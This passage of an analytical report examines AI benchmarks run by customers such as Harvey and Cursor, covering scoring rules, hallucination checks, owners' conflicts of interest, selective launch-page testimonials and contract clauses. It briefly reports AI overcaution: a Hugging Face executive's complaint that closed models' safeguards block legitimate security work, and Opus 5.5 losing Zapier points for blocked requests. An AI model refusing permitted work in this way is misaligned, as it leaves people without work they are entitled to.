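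Missed criteria are likely to cluster because of how Harvey's lawyers write rubrics. In the software takeover task, each of the nine planted legal issues has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the financial exposure and the recommended action, according to Grupen and colleagues. A model that overlooks an issue probably misses all of its criteria. If every failure happened this way, a model with a 96.3% chance of catching each issue would complete the task 71% of the time (0.963⁹). Gemini 4 Argon's 27% lies between the two extremes, which suggests that it overlooks some issues entirely and also misses individual criteria on issues it finds.

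The length of the rubrics also explains part of the gap. The rubrics for the public tasks that Anthropic ran have between 23 and 194 criteria. Even if its errors were independent, a model this accurate would complete a 23-criterion task 42% of the time, and short tasks like that raise the average. But short tasks can't explain the whole gap, because the median rubric has 56 criteria.

The same figures show that the average failed task came close to passing. Gemini 4 Argon missed 3.7% of 7,200 criteria, or about 266, and failed the equivalent of 87.5 tasks, so its average failed task missed about three criteria out of 60. A partner who knew where the three faults were could probably correct them quickly. Finding them is the slow part, and may require rereading the contracts. Artificial Analysis now also publishes the share of tasks in which a model misses no more than one or two criteria,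 which may be more useful than the headline score to a firm whose lawyers check everything anyway.

Gemini 4 Argon leads the Vals ranking, but the order at the top is uncertain because its score has a standard error of about four points and the next four models are all within four points of it. One of these, Muse Ember, cost $0.12 per task, compared with $10.55 for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Whether the findings hold on the public tasks

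Harvey's main finding, that models meet most criteria but complete few tasks, also holds on the public tasks. Sonnet 5 met 88.3% of the criteria but completed 8.9% of the tasks. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rank in the same order in Mercor's results as in Harvey's and Artificial Analysis's.

Harvey put Fable 5 ahead of Opus 5 by two tasks, but the other results don't support that ranking. Mercor put Opus 5 ahead by 3.4 points, and in Anthropic's results Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 6.7 points. Harvey's two-task lead was small to begin with, and the public tasks are better evidence because there are many more of them.

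Opus 5's scores are also surprisingly far apart. It completed 23.6% of the public tasks in Anthropic's test and 11.7% of the private tasks in Harvey's, a gap of nearly four standard errors. The 17 impossible criteria can't explain the whole gap, because at worst they would have lowered 23.6% to about 20%. Different judges and harnesses probably explain some of it. Mercor's score for the same model, 17.8%, is almost six points below Anthropic's, and if both used much the same public tasks, that difference must come mostly from method.

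Another possibility is that Opus 5 had an advantage on the public tasks, which Harvey released on 6 May, 11 weeks before Opus 5 came out. Based on figures in Anthropic's cards, the share of criteria Opus 5 met was 5.5 percentage points higher than Sonnet 5's on the public tasks, but only 2.9 points higher on the private ones. A model trained on the public tasks or close imitations could show this pattern, but so could a model that is better at the kinds of task more common in the public set. Anthropic also repaired its grading after it tested Sonnet 5, which may have added a little to the difference. The scores don't show that Anthropic trained on the tasks.

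An evaluator could test this explanation by running both sets of tasks with the same harness and judges. If Opus 5 still did twice as well on the public tasks while older models did about equally well on both, leaked or imitated tasks would become a much more likely cause.

### How a check for invented facts changed the ranking

By November, both outside evaluators had replaced their first versions. Vals AI kept Harvey's two judges and scoring rule. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to add a check of every document against the task's source files, because Harvey had found in studies with legal professionals that invented facts strongly influence which work lawyers prefer. A task scores zero if the check finds a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis also replaced its single judge with a panel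 of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that the judges showed little preference for their own makers' models.

Nine models appear in both sets of results. The table uses their highest effort setting at Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Vals AI v1.1 | Artificial Analysis v1.1 | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
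| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is about 0.63. A law firm that relied on Vals AI would choose Muse Wonder from this list, and one that relied on Artificial Analysis would choose GPT-6.2 Astra, which Vals AI ranks fifth.

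The new check probably explains most of the disagreement. The four models at the top of the table, which invent facts fairly often, score 9 to 14 points lower at Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's four models rarely invent facts, and their scores change by no more than 1.5 points. If the new harness or judges were the main cause, they would probably affect OpenAI's models too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Artificial Analysis changed everything at once. Artificial Analysis could settle the question by publishing each model's score without the check.

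Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. Vals AI's version rewards work that covers every point in the rubric, even if the work also contains something false. Artificial Analysis's version also requires the rest of the document to be reliable. Most law firms would presumably care about both coverage and reliability, but a firm that reads only the headline scores would not notice the difference between the two versions.

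Harvey uses Vals AI's scores to compare other companies' models with one of its own, because it finds those scores track its internal method more closely. That suggests Vals AI's rerun succeeded, though Harvey doesn't publish the pairs of scores that would show how closely the two agree.

### Why Claude Fable 5.2 scores so low

Fable 5.2 completed six of the 120 tasks at Vals AI and came 37th out of 44 models, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. This is odd for its family, because in September Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) placed the previous Fable model in the top ten on most of the company's tests.

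Six passes out of 120 are compatible with a long-run score of about 2% to 10%, so chance could account for a few points but not for the gap between this score and those of the leading models. A fault in Vals AI's harness also probably doesn't explain the gap, because Fable 5.2 scored only 7.2% in Artificial Analysis's harness, which is quite different.

Refusals probably have little effect on the scores. In some tasks, another Claude model took over after a refusal. When Vals AI counted those tasks as failures, Fable 5.1's score on Harvey's benchmark fell from 6.67% to 5.83%, a difference of one task out of 120. The effort setting doesn't seem to matter much either. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 scored 6.4% at medium effort and 7.2% at maximum effort, which cost four times as much.

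The strict scoring rule doesn't explain Fable 5.2's poor result. If the model had narrowly missed an unusual number of tasks, it would have a high criterion pass rate and a low all-pass rate. But at Artificial Analysis it met 91.0% of the criteria, compared with 93.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95.5% for Muse Wonder Full. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both met 90.6% and completed about as many tasks as Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also averaged 0.75 material hallucinations per task, which would have made it fail some tasks it otherwise passed at Artificial Analysis, but none at Vals AI.

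Fable 5.2's score can't be compared directly with the 14.2% that Fable 5 got at Artificial Analysis in July, because the tasks, the judges and the scoring rule have all changed since then. Running Fable 5 on the current version would show whether Fable 5.2 is worse at legal work. To learn why Fable 5.2 misses more criteria than its rivals, someone with access to the private tasks would have to read its memos and see which criteria it failed.

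## Who owns the benchmark and what they stand to gain

Harvey let outsiders rerun its tests, but few other owners do. With most customer benchmarks, readers can only consider what the owner would gain from a wrong score. A wrong score would usually hurt a company that only buys models.

Suppose a company sends 50,000 coding tasks a month to a model, and a flawed test leads it to pick one that fails five more tasks in every hundred than the alternative. If each extra failure takes up ten minutes of a programmer's time at $90 an hour, the mistake costs 2,500 × $15 = $37,500 a month. Going by Amp's figures, a test run costs a few hundred dollars in model use, plus staff time. The company bears the loss itself, whereas a model developer that exaggerates its own scores may sell more.

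Customers that can easily switch suppliers are even more credible. Amp moved most of its users from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one overnight, so it had little reason to flatter either developer. A company that had built its whole product around one model would find it harder to publish a bad score, because it would be telling its customers that the product was weak.

But these incentives apply to the scores a company acts on, and it could publish different ones. The company would still bear the consequences of its own bad choices, but that wouldn't protect anyone who relied on the published scores.

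### How Cursor's interests changed in 2026

At the start of the year, Cursor bought access to other companies' models and also trained its own, called Composer. When a user picks Composer over Claude, Cursor doesn't have to pay Anthropic, so it probably gains from a good Composer score even though it sells access to both.

In April, Cursor and SpaceXAI announced a partnership to train models, which Cursor (2026) later described as the start of the acquisition process. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Grok 4.5, the first joint model, came out on July 8. Two days later, *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Cursor was building a general-purpose agent to compete with Anthropic's. Grok 4.6 followed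 on August 12, and the purchase closed on August 14.

On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change in Cursor's ownership. It proposed November 12 as the end date, the longest notice the contract provided, and said it would not give Cursor any future models in the meantime.

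Cursor could bear the loss. It says OpenAI's models handled only 5% of its traffic, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Cut Cursor's Access Over Just 5% of Its Usage* (2026). OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, not to anything Cursor had published about OpenAI's models. But the episode showed that a developer can cut off a large customer in 11 weeks. A company that got most of its models from one developer would have reason to consider that risk before publishing an unflattering score.

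Anthropic called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" in an undated customer story. The story discusses Claude Fable 5, which came out on June 9, two months after Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceXAI. It mentions Cursor's own models but not the partnership. Anthropic considers Cursor neutral because it supports every major frontier model. That is a decent reason to trust Cursor's comparison of Claude with Gemini, since it sells both, but a poor reason to trust its comparison of either with Composer, its own model. By November Anthropic's reason no longer held, because Cursor belonged to a competing developer and no longer listed OpenAI's newest models.

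Anthropic has continued to quote CursorBench. According to LLMReference, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2 states that Cursor measured and reported all the scores independently (that is, of Anthropic). The change of owner arguably makes a high Claude score more convincing, because SpaceX would rather see Grok score highest. However, Cursor earns money from selling Claude, so a high Claude score isn't entirely against its interest.

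### Whether CursorBench favors its owner's models

The table shows each selected model's highest score on three copies of Cursor's results page. The first copy is from before the purchase closed. Only the order within each column matters, because the versions differ.

| Model | July 28 (version 3.2) | November 8 (version 4.0) | December 1 (version 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | 65.4% |
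| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 46.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.7% | – | – |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | – |

Cursor's benchmark page does little to promote its owner's models. In November, eight of the 18 other models beat the owner's Grok 4.7 at their best settings. One of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, cost $1.12 per task, compared with $6.01 for Grok 4.7. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, came last, so readers have little reason to doubt the company.

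LLMReference recorded scores from version 4.0 on September 10, so Cursor must have introduced it within four weeks of the purchase. The in-house models' scores fell sharply on the new tasks. Of the 26 configurations on both the July and November pages, Composer 2.5 had the second-largest drop, at 28.4 points. Grok 4.6, which came out between those dates, fell even further from its August score.

Version 4.1, by contrast, shifted scores in Grok's favor. In averages calculated from Cursor's results, the eight Grok configurations tested on both versions gained 1.25 points, while Anthropic's 15 lost 2.1 and OpenAI's five lost 1.5. This moved Grok more than three points closer to Claude. The shift probably has an innocent explanation. Version 4.1 gave agents more time, and Grok 4.7 used it, producing 29% more tokens per task at its highest setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which has no tie to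 Cursor, gained about as much as Grok did.

The size of the shift is still informative because an owner could try several reasonable time limits and keep the one that suited its own model, without changing any task or grade. There is no evidence that Cursor did this, but the published table would not reveal it if it had.

A benchmark's owner could also favor a supplier. Cursor depends on Anthropic for some of the models its users like best, and Claude models took the top two places in November. But by December Gemini 4 Neon led Fable 5.2 by 4.1 points, so Cursor doesn't seem to be protecting Anthropic's position.

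Bias against OpenAI is harder to rule out. Cursor spends weeks fitting its harness to a new model when it gets early access, and it has little reason to keep improving the fit for a supplier that is leaving. Such neglect would lower OpenAI's scores even if Cursor graded every answer fairly. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 25.5 points between versions 3.2 and 4.0 of the benchmark at its highest setting, compared with 23.4 for Claude Opus 5, but the new tasks could easily account for such a small difference.

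In early November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and the test results together under "Models" and no longer listed Composer there. This may be why Composer 2.5 had disappeared from the results by December. Its removal took the worst score for an in-house model off the page, but several other developers' models disappeared at the same time.

### Why the newest OpenAI models are missing

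The newest OpenAI models on the November and December pages belong to the GPT-5.6 family, which was already listed in July. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was six days after OpenAI's notice to Cursor.

The next day, GitHub added Astra to Copilot, which competes with Cursor (GitHub, 2026). GitHub reported that in its internal testing, Astra did better on long coding tasks than earlier OpenAI models and took fewer steps.

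Cursor's results pages don't explain the gap. The most likely reason is OpenAI's decision not to provide future models to Cursor, since the notice names Astra as the upcoming model. But Cursor may still have been able to test it. OpenAI lists the model in its general API documentation (*GPT-6 Astra*), and Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, expected that users could keep using OpenAI models in Cursor with their own access keys. Neither company has said whether Cursor could have bought access through the API to run its benchmark.

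Cursor may also have decided that the test wasn't worth paying for. A high score for Astra would have advertised a model that Cursor's users could get more easily from Copilot.

The December page doesn't show whether OpenAI ended supply on November 12. It contains new scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.1, and LLMReference was still recording version 4.0 scores on November 16. Cursor could have run version 4.1 before the cutoff and published the scores afterwards, or it could still have had access.

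Whatever the cause, the omission misleads anyone who uses the table to compare developers. In December, OpenAI's best score was 24.5 points below Google's, but the OpenAI model was at least four months old, and the page has no note about this.

### Harvey Tenet: a model tested by the benchmark's owner

Harvey has also started to train models. It built its first, Harvey Tenet, with the AI infrastructure company Fireworks by further training Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights. Harvey then scored Tenet on the private tasks of its own Legal Agent Benchmark.

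Each training exercise had the same structure as a task in the benchmark. The model attempted each exercise eight times, a model judge graded the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for meeting every criterion, which is what the benchmark counts.

Harvey used about 1,750 exercises for training, which it describes as similar to the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark's public set has 1,749 tasks, so the two may largely overlap. Training on public tasks and testing on private ones would be normal practice, and any other developer could do it. But Harvey controls the private tasks and their rubrics. Even if no private task entered the training data, its staff know what kind of work scores well on them.

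Harvey took one useful precaution by training Tenet with a judge, Kimi 2.6, that is not one of the benchmark's two judges. This made Tenet less likely to learn the particular scoring tendencies of the judges that would grade it.

Tenet completed almost twice as many of the 120 private tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of about 11 tasks, or nine percentage points. That is probably a real improvement. If, for example, Tenet had passed 15 tasks that Kimi K3 failed and failed four that Kimi K3 passed, 19 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about one time in fifty.

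The result on Harvey's separate test of contract work is much weaker. Tenet gained two percentage points, or one task, on a private set of 50 tasks. Harvey calls Tenet's score state of the art, but Harvey ran every model on that test itself, and a lead could depend on one or two contracts.

Harvey's comparisons with rivals also mix methods. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Harvey ran its own test of Tenet but took the other models' scores from Vals AI. It also gave Tenet an extra tool for signaling that it had finished. Vals AI's newer harness prompts models that stop without signaling that they have finished, which suggests that some had been losing points for this omission.

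Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness on the corporate law part of Mercor's APEX-Agents test, but compared the result with the scores Mercor had published for other models. Harvey found that its harness raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5% before any training. It raised Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. The 67.5% is therefore the right baseline for measuring what the training achieved. Harvey deserves credit for printing these figures in its appendix, and for reporting that Tenet improved only from 36.0% to 36.8% on the hard part of a test by Scale AI, a difference it calls statistically insignificant.

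The best outside check came from an older Mercor test of legal work. Mercor ran Tenet on 100 private tasks and did not show Harvey the tasks, the runs or the individual scores, so Harvey had no control over the result. But Mercor had also helped Harvey build and review Tenet's training data. Mercor sells such data, so it benefits from the publicity when Tenet scores well. In ISO/IEC's terms, the test was independent of Harvey, but Mercor may not have been impartial.

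### Investors and funders

Two developers whose models Harvey ranks have financial ties to it. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey's first funding round in 2022, and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led a $100 million round in 2024. In its announcement of Tenet, Harvey thanks seven technical partners and doesn't mention investors.

If these investors influenced Harvey's scores, they gained little from it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored well below every Claude model in the results Harvey published between May and July 2026, and Mercor's separate tests were consistent with this.

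An investor's interests are mixed. OpenAI would like its own models to score well, but a fund that owns shares in Harvey also gains when Harvey picks the best model for its customers. A small shareholding probably creates much less pressure than full ownership, because a minority investor usually can't decide who runs the company, as SpaceX can at Cursor.

The best-known dispute over hidden funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as an example of how hidden benchmarks can go wrong. OpenAI announced its score before Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions.

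Neither the funding nor the access shows that OpenAI's score was too high. Somebody has to pay mathematicians to write hard problems, and a developer can fund a test without training on it. The access matters more than the funding, because readers have to trust a developer that holds the answers not to use them, even by accident. Readers who saw the score when it came out could not take this into account.

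Wu and colleagues also mention that Epoch AI later found errors in some of the problems during an internal review. The errors are a separate fault from the late disclosure, but both went unnoticed longer because outsiders couldn't inspect the test.

Cursor's case is less serious, because newspapers had covered its sale to SpaceX before any scores from after the sale appeared. But the notes accompanying its November and December scores don't mention SpaceX, so a lawyer or civil servant who followed a link from a model's launch page could easily have taken Cursor for an ordinary customer.

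### What a useful disclosure would contain

A short factual note would have helped that reader, but a general statement that "conflicts of interest may exist" would not. On November 8, the note might have said that SpaceX owns Cursor and develops Grok, that Cursor trains Composer and helped train Grok 4.5, that Cursor sells access to other developers' models, and that OpenAI has refused to supply Cursor with models released after August 28.

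For customer benchmarks in general, a useful note would cover:

- which of the listed models the company, its owner or its subsidiaries train
- which developers hold shares in the company, how large the stakes are, and whether they come with a seat on the board
- which developers it buys from, and roughly how much of its traffic depends on each
- whether any developer paid for the test or provided free use or early access
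- who outside the company has seen the private tasks, rubrics or answers
- who ran each score and in which harness, if these differ between models
- which major models are missing, and why

Few companies would want to publish exact traffic shares, which are commercially sensitive, but "more than half" or "less than a tenth" would be enough to show whether a company depends too heavily on a supplier to risk offending it. Stakes held through large investment funds are hard to trace, and listing every indirect holding would make the important ones hard to find. A reasonable rule would be to name any developer that owns part of the company directly or through its own fund.

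The note also needs a date, because the owner's interests can change. An account of Cursor's interests that was accurate in March would have been incomplete by the end of April and badly wrong by the middle of August, although the test kept the same name.

Disclosure helps readers see which comparisons to check, such as Grok against Claude on CursorBench or Tenet against Kimi K3 in the same harness, but it can't correct a score. Many people will see a CursorBench score in a developer's announcement and never visit Cursor's website, so the developer that quotes the score should repeat the disclosure beside it.

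## Which results are published

OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its launch page, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), quotes six statements from people at five companies, all favorable. Readers can't tell from the page whether the other partners were equally pleased.

### From early access to the launch page

Anthropic's account of the period before Claude Opus 4.6's release describes how customers come to make such statements. A small group gets a pre-production version of the model a few days before everyone else. At the app builder bolt.new, testers set up a shared channel but kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid influencing each other. Harvey brought in experienced lawyers and ran BigLaw Bench. Lovable ran its benchmarks while its engineers built apps with the model to get a feel for it.

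The customers then tell Anthropic what they found, and Anthropic says this feedback shapes the version it releases. That probably improves the model, but an early-access score may then belong to a slightly different model from the one on sale. Harvey's score of 90.2% on BigLaw Bench, the first above 90% for a Claude model, came from early access. Anthropic doesn't say whether Harvey repeated the test after the release.

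Anthropic adds that "not all of the feedback was glowing", but its article names no faults in Opus 4.6. The nearest thing to criticism comes from a Shopify engineer, who called it one of the first early-access periods that had produced no substantial feedback, presumably because the engineer had found more to criticize in earlier models.

Customers can't discuss an unreleased model freely. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, protected any information that a party "would reasonably understand to be confidential", which would surely include an unreleased model. The duty of confidentiality ended once the information became public, so customers could talk about a model after its launch. It is less clear whether they could have published a bad score for an early version that Anthropic later changed.

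Under the same 2024 terms, the customer agreed to "consider in good faith" any request for an executive's statement about the company's "motivation for using the Services". The customer could refuse, but a company that tested a model and decided against it has no such motivation to describe, so these requests mostly produce praise. Anthropic's commercial terms still contained a publicity clause in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of companies' terms.

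### What the statements contain

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, includes 24 statements from early-access customers. The table compares them with the six for GPT-5.5, using only the words inside the quotations. In the table, "a number" means any figure for quality, speed or cost, including ratios such as "nearly double".

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer statements | 24 | 6 |
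| Name a test | 3 | 0 |
| Give a number | 8 | 0 |
| Name the comparison model | 13 | 1 |
| State the number of tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Report a weakness | 0 | 0 |

In two of the Opus 5 statements, the speakers place the model slightly below Claude Fable 5, but they mean this as praise because Opus 5 costs half as much. One of the six GPT-5.5 statements comes from a vice president at NVIDIA, who mentions that the model runs on NVIDIA's hardware, so NVIDIA is a supplier as well as a customer.

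Three of the eight numbers for Opus 5 concern only cost, speed or the amount of text the model generates. The other five measure quality and are hard to interpret. For example, Lovable reports that Opus 5 is "up 22% over Opus 4.7" on its hardest coding tasks. If Opus 4.7 solved half of those tasks, Opus 5 solved either 61% or 72%, depending on whether Lovable means percent or percentage points. Lovable also chose an older model for its comparison, which usually shows a larger gain. Most of the other customers that name a comparison model chose Opus 4.8, the direct predecessor.

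Box, which sells document management software, reports an improvement of 8% overall, 11% in data analysis and 17% in due diligence. If the 8% is an average over all its workflows, the ones it doesn't mention must have improved by less than 8% on average. If there were five equally weighted workflows, the other three would have improved by an average of 4%.

In the most informative statement, a customer reports that Opus 5 was nine percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.8 on financial modeling and took 60% less time, but doesn't give the number of tasks. If the two models' results differed on 15% of the tasks, a nine-point gain would be about 2.6 standard errors on 120 tasks and 1.3 on 30, so a reader can't tell whether the evidence is strong or only suggestive.

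The developers' text on these pages is less one-sided than the customers' statements. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 is still behind its Mythos 5 model on cybersecurity and has "important limitations" on long autonomous research tasks. OpenAI's table shows GPT-5.5 scoring 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a public coding test, compared with 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Customers that have several tests can also choose which one to mention. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Cognition said the model was state of the art on its "internal testing benchmark" (the wording on OpenAI's English page), which apparently measures how well Cognition's agent Devin tests software. Cognition gave no score and didn't mention FrontierCode, its better-known benchmark. OpenAI's results table did include FrontierCode. On that benchmark's main set of tasks, Astra scored 53.3%, Opus 5 53.4% and Fable 5 53.5%. Chance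 could easily explain such small differences, so the two tests don't contradict each other, but a reader of the quotation alone would think Astra had a clear lead.

Three other companies made similar statements at the Astra launch. Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol without giving figures. Higgsfield, which makes creative tools, gave a best-case figure, reporting that Astra used up to 20% fewer tokens than other models it had tested.

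The choice of test matters even more for Harvey's results on GPT-5.5. The newsletter article *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 for Autonomous Enterprise AI Work* gives the model's BigLaw Bench score as 91.7% and quotes Harvey's head of applied research calling it one of the strongest performances to date. In May, Harvey reported that the same model had completed 2.1% of the private tasks in its Legal Agent Benchmark. OpenAI could not have quoted that figure in April, because Harvey had not yet released the benchmark. The first score is the share of marks earned, and the second is the share of tasks completed flawlessly. Both are legitimate, but they would give a law firm very different ideas of what it could delegate.

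Zapier, which sells tools for automating office work, avoids part of this problem by running its own test, AutomationBench, and keeping a public leaderboard. Anthropic quoted the test in July, when Opus 5 led, and OpenAI quoted it in September, when Astra scored 41.4% and Opus 5 26.9%. Each developer cited the test when its own model did well, but readers could look up the other models' scores. In its notes to the later launch of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that Zapier ran that model itself during early access and counted blocked requests as failures, and that this lowered the score.

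### How selection can create a gain

Suppose 50 customers test a new model that is exactly as good as the old one. Each measures the difference with a standard error of three points, which is slightly smaller than 120 shared tasks would usually give. About half the customers will find a gain and half a loss. The best result will typically be a gain of 6.7 points, and the fifth best will be a gain of about four.

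If the developer quotes the best five results, readers will see an average gain of about five points. Each of the five customers has reported its result accurately. Readers might find the agreement between five separate companies especially convincing, although the developer produced it by choosing them.

The size of the effect depends on how many customers ran a test as well as on how many the developer quotes:

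| Customers who tested | Best results quoted | Average gain shown when the true gain is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 24 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 24 | 5.0 points |

Anthropic doesn't state how many customers tested Opus 5, so a reader can't tell which row of the table best matches the 24 statements on its page. The table assumes that the developer chooses purely by score, but a marketing team probably also wants well-known companies and a mix of industries, which would weaken the effect.

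The true gain from a new model can also differ between companies, because the model may be much better at debugging and slightly worse at drafting contracts. Suppose true gains vary between companies with a standard deviation of four points around an average of zero, and each test still has a chance error with a standard deviation of three points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and the best five average about 8.5. Roughly 5.4 points of that would be real for those five companies and 3.1 would be luck, but a typical reader's company should still expect no gain.

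These calculations don't show that the Opus 5 statements are wrong. Mercor's legal tests, for example, also found a large improvement over Opus 4.8. But the launch page would have included favorable quotations even if there had been no improvement, so the quotations are weak evidence that Opus 5 is better.

### Selective disclosure on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have measured a similar effect on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

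In the researchers' simulation, a developer that tested ten versions and kept the best gained about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. Some of that gain can be real, because the versions may differ in quality and a developer should release the best one, but the rest is luck, as with the 50 customers.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. They also submitted private versions of their own to measure the advantage.

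The Arena's operators disputed the findings, replying that every developer was free to submit more models and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. The second argument is reasonable for someone who wants to pick a model, but the published score still includes some luck. The operators could have helped readers allow for that by publishing the number of versions each developer had tried, even without their scores.

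In December 2024, after Cohere's researchers first complained, the operators promised in a published policy to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues still saw differences afterwards. When the study came out, the operators said they would change how the site chooses models for its contests, but they rejected the proposal to publish every private score.

Launch-page statements are harder to correct than Arena scores. A released model on the Arena keeps collecting votes, which can gradually correct a score that started high by luck, while a customer's quotation stays as it was on launch day. The Arena's operators also had records of every private version, whereas only the developer knows how many customers tested a model and how many it asked for a statement. The developer could publish those two numbers without breaching anyone's confidentiality. Registering tests in advance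 would reveal more, because outsiders could see which results were never published.

### Contracts that restrict publication

Some software sellers prohibit customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. In the database industry, this prohibition is called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. Oracle responded by adding one to its license.

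These clauses still exist. *DeWitt Clause*, an undated post on a Google forum for cloud developers, points out that Google's terms required customers to get written consent before publishing benchmark results for Spanner, which is a database rather than an AI model. Luma AI, which makes video-generating models, prohibited the publication of benchmarks in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks*. The tracker calls this type of clause common and finds it on 281 of 352 platforms. But it counts more than 4,000 such clauses, or about 15 per platform, so the category must include much more than limits on benchmarks.

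Neither Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms nor the *Service Specific Terms*, the supplement that applied in November 2026, prohibited customers from publishing test results. The 2024 terms also gave customers ownership of the model's answers, so a company could publish examples along with its scores.

The commercial terms that ConductAtlas recorded also prohibit using Anthropic's services "to build a competing product or service" without approval. A company that trains its own models might wonder whether it may use Claude's benchmark results to improve them. In practice, Cursor publishes Claude's scores beside those of its own models, and Anthropic quotes them.

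A developer that controls early access has less need for a DeWitt clause. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms allow it to remove a customer from its optional access programs with whatever notice, if any, the program's terms provide. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used this power to punish a bad review, but a customer might still worry that it could.

### Unfavorable results that customers publish

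Some customers publish unfavorable results anyway. OpenAI promised on its launch page that GPT-5.5 would use significantly fewer tokens on coding tasks than GPT-5.4. Less than two weeks later, Amp, whose own tests had cost more with the new model, called the efficiency claim overstated. The new model could use fewer tokens and still cost more, because OpenAI charges more per token for it. Harvey published low scores for OpenAI's and Google's models despite its investors' links to both companies.

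Customers also complain in the press. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) mentions the testimonials from a law firm and software teams, but also quotes Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Delangue said that the safeguards on closed models block a lot of legitimate security work, which is a serious problem for a company under attack. This was a complaint about closed models in general, not a test of Opus 5, but none of the 24 statements mentions this kind of failure.

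These examples show that unfavorable findings can reach the public, but not how often they do. A company that rejects a model gains little by having its engineers spend time writing about it. The results on customers' own websites are therefore selective too, though less predictably than those on a launch page. Regular records, such as StrongDM's log and Cursor's results page, are the most useful because they also include models that didn't win.

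The developer's selection of which results to publish doesn't affect a company's private decision about which model to buy. A company that tests five models sees all five results, including the bad ones, and can act on them without anyone's permission. Some of these decisions later become visible. When Amp replaced Gemini 3 Pro after about a week, its users could see the change, and Google could not prevent that.

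## How outsiders can check a test they cannot see

If a benchmark's tasks are published, outsiders can look for faults in them, but developers can also train on them. Most owners therefore keep their tasks secret and ask readers to trust them. People who saw only Harvey's scores, for example, had no way to notice the 17 impossible criteria in its private set. Several arrangements can replace part of that trust with evidence.

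### Giving the tasks to a third party

In the simplest arrangement, an outsider holds the private tasks, runs the models and publishes the scores, as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI do with Harvey's set. As long as the outsider decides what to publish, the owner can't quietly change a task or drop a bad result. The outsider may also find faults in the grading, as Vals AI did with the missing tracked changes.

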